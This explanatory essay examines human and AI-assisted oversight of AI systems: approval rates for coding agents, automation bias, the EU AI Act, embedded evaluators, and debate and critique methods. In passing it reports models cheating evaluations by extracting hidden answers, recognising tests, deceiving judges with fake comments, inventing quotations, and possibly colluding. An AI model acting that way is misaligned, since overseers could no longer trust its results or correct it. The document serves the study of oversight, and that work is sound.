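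In the main experiment, the students accepted 30% of the wrong programs before the model's training and 48% afterwards. If the bank's AI system proposed 200 changes a week and 10 of them were wrong, reviewers would let through three faulty changes a week at the first rate and nearly five at the second. The bank can't assume its own rates would be similar. Its engineers are more experienced than the students and may take longer than ten minutes, but a change to a payment system can cause a failure in a part of the program that the reviewer never opened.

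An AI system may also pass a test without doing the work, so a pass is good evidence only if the system could not see the test or tamper with it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that its score depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and counted cheating. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

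The engineer could ask for a formal proof along with the code and then read only the specification. For payment code, the specification might require that no transfer creates or destroys money. A program that charges a customer twice for one purchase would satisfy this, because both transfers balance. The engineer would have to think to add a rule that each purchase can lead to at most one payment.

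## People approving AI actions and AI releases

The bank's engineer could also let the AI system run commands, change files and install the new payment code by itself. A mistake would then take effect at once, unless the system had to ask a person first, an arrangement called a human in the loop.

### What an approver needs

The agent proposes an action and waits for a person to read a short description and approve, edit or refuse the action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this role from that of a human "on the loop", who watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a human "over the loop", who sets goals and reviews overall results.

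Suppose the agent asks to delete a folder called "old_payments". The engineer needs information about what the folder contains and whether there is a backup. They need time to look, and enough competence to know that the accounting software still reads those files. They also need the authority to refuse, even if this delays a release, and a reason to do so. If managers complain about every delay but never ask who approved a harmful command, the engineer's safest choice is to click "approve".

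An engineer approving an action often relies on the agent's description of it. If the description is "remove unused files" and omits that no other copy exists, the engineer approves the deletion without knowing it is permanent. Seeing the exact command avoids relying on the description, but commands can be hard to read. A series of actions can also do harm even when each one looks harmless. If an agent reads a customer list, compresses it and uploads the file, it has leaked the list, but an engineer who sees only the upload request may not realise it.

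### Evidence on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It can lead them to miss a problem that the machine doesn't flag, or to follow advice they could have recognised as wrong. Linda Skitka and colleagues found both errors in 1999 in a simulated flying task. People with a reliable but imperfect computer aid monitored the flight less well than people without one. Automation bias can affect experts too. Dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

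The bias depends partly on effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An approver is in a similar position, because approving takes one click, while refusing means finding another way to do the task.

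People don't always defer to machines. Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that judges in Kentucky changed their decisions when they received a risk-scoring tool, then drifted back towards their old habits. A person reviewing a machine's recommendations can therefore overrule it when it is right.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). It did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people.

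A reviewer can make results worse. Suppose an AI system decides 90 of 100 cases correctly, and a reviewer overturns 5 of its 10 mistakes but also 9 of its 90 correct decisions. Only 86 final decisions are then right. This is likely to happen more often as AI becomes better than people at more tasks. But accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and an approver's main job is to stop the few actions that would do serious damage. The reviewer may still be worth having if the new errors are needless refusals and one of the corrected mistakes would have deleted a database.

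### How often users approve what coding agents propose

The best figures on approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Many users avoid the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

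Users who review every request carefully might still approve 97% of them, because most requests may be safe. Anthropic therefore tested what people do when a request is dangerous. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

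Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People caught only 6 that the classifier missed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943.

These testers had less reason to refuse than the bank's engineer, because they worked in a test environment and had no data of their own to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because agents that rarely stop to ask get more work done. The catch rate for engineers guarding their own systems may be much higher than 13.6%. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to them, because an engineer who answers hundreds of requests a day will probably also get tired of them.

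Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

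Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of the plan rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few decisions about what the agent will do than to hundreds of decisions about single steps.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

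### The arithmetic of volume

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, and ten of them (0.5%) are faulty. A reviewer checks a random 10% of the actions and catches 60% of the faults among them. The 200 reviewed actions contain one fault on average, so the reviewer catches an average of 0.6 of the ten faults. The overall false accept rate is 94%, even though the reviewer catches most of the faults they see.

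*faults caught = all faults × share that reaches the reviewer × share the reviewer catches*

Training the reviewer to catch every fault would raise the number caught only from 0.6 to 1. Reviewing all 2,000 actions would raise it to 6, but at one minute each this would take over 33 hours a day. Choosing which actions the reviewer sees helps much more than training. The table assumes that the reviewer catches 60% of faults in every case, although someone reading all 2,000 actions would probably catch a smaller share.

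| Actions reviewed | Reviewer's time | Faults seen | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 3.3 hours | 1 | 0.6 |
| All | 33.3 hours | 10 | 6 |
| Riskiest 10%, containing half the faults | 3.3 hours | 5 | 3 |
| Riskiest 10%, containing 90% of the faults | 3.3 hours | 9 | 5.4 |

If a program selects the right actions for review, the same reviewer catches nine times as many faults in the same time. But the bank then depends on that program, because nobody reviews the actions it leaves out.

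According to Anthropic, Claude Code can read files and edit files within the project without a check. A classifier checks other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. A fast first pass stops anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reviews what the first stopped. In an early test, the two passes together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

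At those rates, the classifier would stop about 8 of the bank's ten daily faults, along with about 8 harmless actions. A person could examine 16 actions carefully. However, Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions where somebody had noticed the problem, so they can't show how the classifier performs on faults that nobody noticed. The bank's faults may also differ in kind from those cases. An edit that makes the payment program charge customers twice changes a project file, so it would not reach the classifier. Anthropic relies on people to find such errors later in code review.

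Selection also requires understanding what the user has agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The agent could also try to argue that an action is safe, so Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's messages.

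The bank could check the selection by sampling the actions the program passes. Suppose that each day the program selects 180 actions containing nine faults, leaving one fault among the remaining 1,820, and the reviewer checks a random 20 of those. At a 60% catch rate, the reviewer will find a missed fault about once every 150 days. If the program is much worse and leaves five faults, the reviewer will still find one only about once a month, so it would take months to tell a good program from a bad one. Planting known faults, as Anthropic did with its testers, is faster, but it only tests for the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant.

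### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

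These articles cover most of what the engineer needed before deciding about the folder. They don't limit how many decisions one person may review or require evidence that reviewers catch a certain share of faults. They also don't apply to most coding agents, because they cover only high-risk systems, which are mainly those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, or as safety components of products. At the bank, the credit-scoring software would normally count as high-risk, but the one-to-one face match would not. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometrics, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

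None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date for high-risk uses listed in the Act to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, to allow time for technical standards and support, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. EU data-protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions.

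The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that such duties protect people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't do the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore do harm by making faulty systems look safe enough to adopt and letting vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for them. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm.

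The permission experiment supports Green's first step, at least for long runs of routine requests. A legal duty to make people aware of automation bias doesn't mean they will overcome it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person in the loop can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

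There is still a good case for keeping a person responsible. If the bank refuses someone a loan, they need a person who can explain the decision and change it. A person may also notice a problem that no rule or classifier was designed to catch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it.

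An engineer who clicks through 200 requests a day hardly meets that condition. The manager who decides what the agent may do and how many people review it comes much closer. Making that manager responsible would answer part of Green's objection, because the manager can withdraw an unsafe system and would have a reason to ask for evidence that the reviews work.

### Testing a model before release

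When a developer releases a model, the developer approves in one decision everything the model will later do for its users, and therefore tests it first. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as planning laboratory work or breaking into computers, and others measure what it tends to do, such as deceiving users or evading supervision. Testers also try to get past the model's safeguards.

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams examined the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks.

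Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examining the finished model is not enough. A model can do damage inside the company developing it long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo's third reason is that models can recognise when they are being tested.

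### When a model recognises a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The dataset has 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. Each model read a record and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 76% to 89%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, which means it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one 89% of the time. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

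Part of this score may come from the mix of records. About 76% of the tests were chats, compared with 56% of the real records, so a model that labelled every chat a test and every coding session real would score about 60%. Scores near 90% are too high for the mix alone to explain. The results also depended on which model had written the replies in the real records, which the researchers partly corrected for.

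A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Counting such remarks can understate the problem, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to test recognition and the model's safety-related behaviour changed. These experiments are better evidence than the remarks alone that recognising a test affects behaviour.

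A measured failure rate can be badly wrong if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, 1,000 tests will produce about 4 failures, and the developer will estimate a rate of 0.4%. The measured rate can also be too high, because a model may behave worse in a simulation if it has worked out that its actions there have no consequences.

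The limit on judging by output alone also applies when a model judges whether it is being tested. The model can distinguish tests from real use only as accurately as the differences between them allow. Developers can make tests more like real use by building them from records of it. They can also monitor the model's behavior in everyday work inside the company, but outside evaluators can check that behavior only if the company gives them access.

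### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from the evaluator METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can require them to redact sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

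A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies how models behave, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and Transluce published the terms of its own agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Conditions |
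|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | First phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment; no publication of results on internal-only models |
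| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the evaluators have narrow tasks, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

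These limits matter because a company that chooses what evaluators see could steer them away from its weakest point. The agreements reduce this danger by letting evaluators disclose what they could not examine. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused and give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The evaluators can warn the company and the public, but only the company decides whether to release the model.

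More access would not solve every problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent of the companies they assess, but acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has settled how to fund them.

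METR's first reports from inside Anthropic, published on 5 November, show that an outside evaluator can disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic's report had not indicated any doubt about this.

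The same reader can't check METR's reasoning very far. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing material and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

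## Giving human judges the help of AI

A second AI system could help the bank's engineer review the four hundred lines of payment code by reading them first and pointing out likely mistakes. Alternatively, two systems could argue over whether the code is safe, and the engineer would decide which is right. These methods belong to scalable oversight, a field that tries to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided. The help is worthwhile only if it makes the engineer judge more accurately, and measuring that requires someone who knows the right answer.

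### Testing oversight with people who know too little

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a test design called sandwiching, because researchers choose a task on which the model's ability falls between that of most people and that of experts. People without the expert knowledge use the model however they like, with no help from the experts, until they are satisfied with the results. The experts then score the work. For example, people with no medical training might try to get reliable medical advice from a model, and doctors would afterwards check the advice they had accepted.

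Bowman and colleagues' own experiment was simpler. It used answer keys instead of experts, and participants could only chat with the model. On exam questions from many subjects, people alone got 57% right, the model alone at most 66%, and people using the model 75%. On questions about long stories, with five minutes for each, people alone got 49%, the model alone 67%, and people using the model 77%. Published estimates for experts are 90% or more on both tasks.

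Each task's results came from only four people, because the researchers excluded a fifth person who did better alone than the model did. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which no real overseer would. Even so, the model's help raised their confidence more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the participants' combined answer reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

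### A second model as critic

In critique, one model answers a question, and a second model, the critic, reads the question and the answer and writes comments. Each comment quotes the passage it refers to, and a person checks the comments before judging the answer. The method relies on flaws being easier to recognise once they have been pointed out. An engineer might repeatedly miss a faulty line of code, but if the critic writes that a lost connection makes the program charge a card twice, the engineer can test that in a few minutes.

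OpenAI trained such a critic, CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each one. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the critic to write the kind they rated highly. Because the contractors had planted the bugs, they could tell whether a critique had found a real problem.

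CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself. OpenAI also ran a version of the critic on training answers that one person had rated "flawless". Reviewers who read its critiques agreed that 24% of the answers it flagged deserved a much lower rating, while reviewers without critiques marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. This comparison somewhat favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

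CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also included more nonexistent ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did, but still more than people working without it.

Invented flaws do the most harm when most of the work is good. Suppose the bank's AI system proposes 200 changes a week, 10 of which are wrong. A critic finds 8 of those 10 and invents a serious problem in 20% of the 190 good changes. The engineer then receives 46 reports, 38 of which are false. Believing every report would mean rejecting 38 good changes. But once the engineer learns that about five in six are false, they may start dismissing reports, including the 8 correct ones.

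CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest, because it was based on GPT-4 and OpenAI tested it on short pieces of code. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used newer models on programming problems and visual puzzles, with a weaker model as the judge. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. In those three, the false accept rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and the false reject rate hardly changed. Further rounds of argument did not measurably improve on a single critique.

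In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when given the critic's objection, the judge summarised it and checked the work far less. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a person who reads a critic's comments instead of the code would make the same mistake, a familiar form of automation bias.

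### Two models arguing before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, responding to each other's points. A judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner, and training rewards the model that wins. The method assumes that a lie is harder to defend than the truth, because the liar faces an equally capable opponent who gains by exposing the lie.

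Debate can also reduce a huge task to a small one. Suppose a model claims that a million payments add up to $80 million, and its opponent denies it. The judge can't add up a million numbers, so the first model has to state a total for each half of the list. If the overall total is wrong, either the two halves don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of the half totals is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong total, and the first model has to split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds only one payment is left, so the judge only has to check 20 small additions and look up that payment.

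Irving and colleagues stated this idea as a theorem, "DEBATE = PSPACE". A judge who can make only quick checks could settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would need an extremely long time. But this requires both debaters to play perfectly, and the honest one may need an infeasible amount of computation to do so. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions of debate in which the honest debater needs only a feasible amount, even against an opponent with vastly more.

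### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

In the payments example, the honest opponent can find the wrong half by adding up the numbers. But in an obfuscated argument, one step is wrong and neither debater can work out which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime.

Suppose a dishonest model says that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The model divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a thousand ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but identifying it would help to factor the number, which neither debater can do. The opponent may know from a fast test that the number is not prime. But if it has to guess which range to challenge, it will pick a true claim 999 times in 1,000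 and lose. The judge can't just side with the opponent, because an honest argument about a real prime would look the same. The judge could run the fast test here, but most questions have no such test.

In prover-estimator debate, one model, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The opponent therefore no longer has to pick out the false claim. In the example, the estimator can give every range 99.9%, and the prover can't show that any of these estimates is wrong because it doesn't know where the factor is either. But a thousand claims at 99.9% contain one false claim on average, so they give little support to a conclusion that needs all of them to be true.

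The drawback is that a true conclusion argued this way fails too. The method's guarantee therefore covers only questions that have an argument whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates. It is unclear how many practical questions have such an argument.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) questions another premise, that a person can correctly judge each small piece once models have split up the problem. Some pieces of a research problem still require judgement, and experts disagree on them, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Splitting the problem still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has established how often this is true in safety research.

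### Debates before human and model judges

The best-known favourable result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't see the story and read only three rounds of short arguments. Debaters could quote the story, and a simple program marked each quotation that matched the text. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and answered questions about it. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

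| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, model judges became more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate. This supports the assumption that truth has an advantage in debate, at least when the judge can rely on the quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without the quotations, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different story.

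Hiding the story also made it easy for debate to help, because anything the judge learnt about the story was useful. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran nine tasks with only models as judges. These included mathematics and logic problems in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy throughout. But when nothing was hidden, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better with debate than when they answered the question themselves. When an article was hidden, debate helped the judges, but letting them read the article helped more.

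Consultancy is a weak comparison because the consultant has to argue for a wrong answer half the time, so the 2024 study also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. A lone consultant persuaded the judge about equally often whether that answer was right or wrong. When the model had an opponent, judges were much better at noticing a wrong answer and somewhat worse at accepting a right one.

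The models in both studies are now several generations old. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and collected 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technical subjects. The debaters had no hidden text. About half the judges began with a false belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy after consultancy was 48.8%, slightly lower than before the consultancy.

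This is real progress for people who started out misinformed, but they were still only modestly better than a coin toss and far below Khan and colleagues' 88%. Combining several people's answers, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Among model judges given no false beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

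Judges also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or exploit the reader's first impressions. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. The effect of ordinary rhetoric may be smaller, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI models.

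Such tricks show that training a model to win debates would partly reward style. But they help an honest debater as much as a dishonest one, so they aren't evidence that lies win. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gives some support to the hope that debate favors the truth. It found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs, though this helps the truth only when those beliefs are correct.

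### Training a model through debate

Debate is mainly meant for training models, and Google DeepMind has now tested it for that. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure the results.

When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model learnt to deceive it, for instance by adding remarks written to look like the judge's own comments. Almost 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten solutions did this. The judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. In the debate version, a critic received a higher reward when the judge accepted the solution less often. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and did not fall afterwards. Training on the correct answers reached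 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without the critic and training on the correct answers.

The critic also learnt bad habits. In early trials it wrote at great length and won almost every time, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. They had told it to confirm correct solutions, but attacking them brought more reward, and by the end of training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Mathematics has clear answers, and all the judges were models, so it is still unclear whether this training works on vaguer questions or with human judges.

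AI models can also help a judge by cooperating instead of arguing against each other. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), they reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check. This method is meant particularly for judges who are much weaker than the models and may not be able to tell a good argument from a merely convincing one.

### When the gap grows

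Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseen model pulls ahead of its overseer. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win:

*overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((overseen model's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))*

The overseer has a 50% chance of success against a model with an equal rating, and about a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers gave each model a general rating, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and separate ratings for how well it oversaw and how well it evaded oversight in each of four games. One game was debate, with the judge as overseer. They then estimated how far a lead in general ability carries over to each game.

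For debate, they predicted that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time at a general gap of 400 points. This was the best result of the four games, but only slightly above the 50% a judge would score by tossing a coin. Success fell further as the gap grew. More encouragingly, better models made better judges, while better debaters were hardly any harder to judge.

The estimate already allows for overseeing in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. For example, if three stages each work 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time. The estimate's figures come from simplified games between models that the researchers had told to deceive, so they describe a trend rather than the risk from any real system.

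### Trusting the assistant

An engineer who relies on a critic has to trust it. Another model could check the critic's comments, but then the engineer has to trust that model, and the same is true of any model added after it. People therefore need some evidence they can check without trusting an assistant. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, this was a quotation that a simple program had compared with the story. For the engineer, it might be a test that shows a double charge, and for a mathematician, a machine-checked proof.

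*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most people today use AI in the weakest arrangement, questioning a single model and deciding whether to accept its answer. Its guarantees for such conversations depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in the check. If these rates are 10% and 5%, a false claim survives one check at most about 15% of the time and three independent checks about 0.3% of the time. But a person who misunderstands the question may get all three checks wrong in the same way.

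The same problem affects groups of AI judges. If each of three critics misses 20% of faults, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same fault only 0.8% of the time. Three critics that all miss the same faults are no better than one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 confident errors by a judging program called Jev. In 82 of them, the middle verdict of three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, was the same wrong answer. None of the groups of judges the paper tested was significantly better than the best single judge. This agreement may partly reflect mistakes in the answer key, but the bank still has little reason to assume that a critic from another company will catch what the first one missed.

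Carro and colleagues found that variety can help when judges discuss a case. Panels of seven judges with varied personas, drawn from a pool of five models, improved from 58% to 64% during discussion, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 51% to 48%. Increasing panel size from three to seven made no significant difference.

Giving the models opposed incentives addresses a different weakness. A critic rewarded for finding faults has no incentive to withhold an error it detects, but it may also attack good work, as DeepMind's critic did. It also can't report an error that it shares with the model it is criticising. Engels and colleagues add that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

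Spot checks with known answers directly measure whether the help works. The bank could plant 50 faults in its code and compare what engineers catch with and without the critic. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. But small trials are imprecise. If the engineer and critic together miss 5 of the 50 planted faults, their true miss rate could be from about 3% to 22%.

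Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors inserted were more severe on average and harder for people to spot than the natural mistakes in their tests. Small models could barely tell altered code from the original, but larger ones were better at it, so a capable critic might do well on planted faults by recognizing that the code was altered rather than by finding the fault.

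The bank can plant a fault because its engineers know what the correct code should do. Nobody can plant a fault in an answer that no person yet understands, so the only evidence about the assistant in such cases is its record on questions that people could already answer.

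## Checking that the human checkers are human

A developer that trains a model on people's preferences, or measures how much a critic helps engineers, needs the judgments to come from people. Many of these people work at home, where they can easily use a chatbot. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found several contractors who had lost their jobs for using AI while rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers. One said that people lose their jobs for this "all the time". Some of the projects have more than ten thousand contractors, too many for anyone to watch, so software does much of the checking.

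### A bot with an account and a person with a chatbot

Two kinds of cheating can produce identical answers. In one, a program controls the rater's account and no person takes part. In the other, a person reads the task, pastes it into a chatbot and submits the reply.

A personhood credential helps against bots, because someone who wants a thousand fake raters would have to recruit a thousand enrolled people or rent their credentials. But it doesn't stop a real person with only one account from using a chatbot to do the work, and that person could pass a face check before every task. A firm therefore needs to know whether its problem is bots or people using chatbots before it pays for a solution.

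### What an AI respondent can do

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that completes online surveys by itself. One part reads each page, including pictures and the sound of videos, and enters the answers. The other part has a language model play an invented person with a given age, income, education and home state, and keeps a record of all earlier answers. The program pauses for a realistic reading time and types letter by letter, with typos.

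Surveys often include attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them should get right. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials. One trap asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. Its answers also suited the person it was playing. It got 95.5% of US state capitals right when playing someone with a postgraduate degree, compared with 30% when playing someone who had not finished high school.

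Careful, consistent answers are therefore no longer good evidence of a human respondent. But the experiment doesn't show how many such programs take part in real surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping a panel account for months while the company checks devices and looks for accounts that behave alike. They also object that Westwood did not release the code. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise it.

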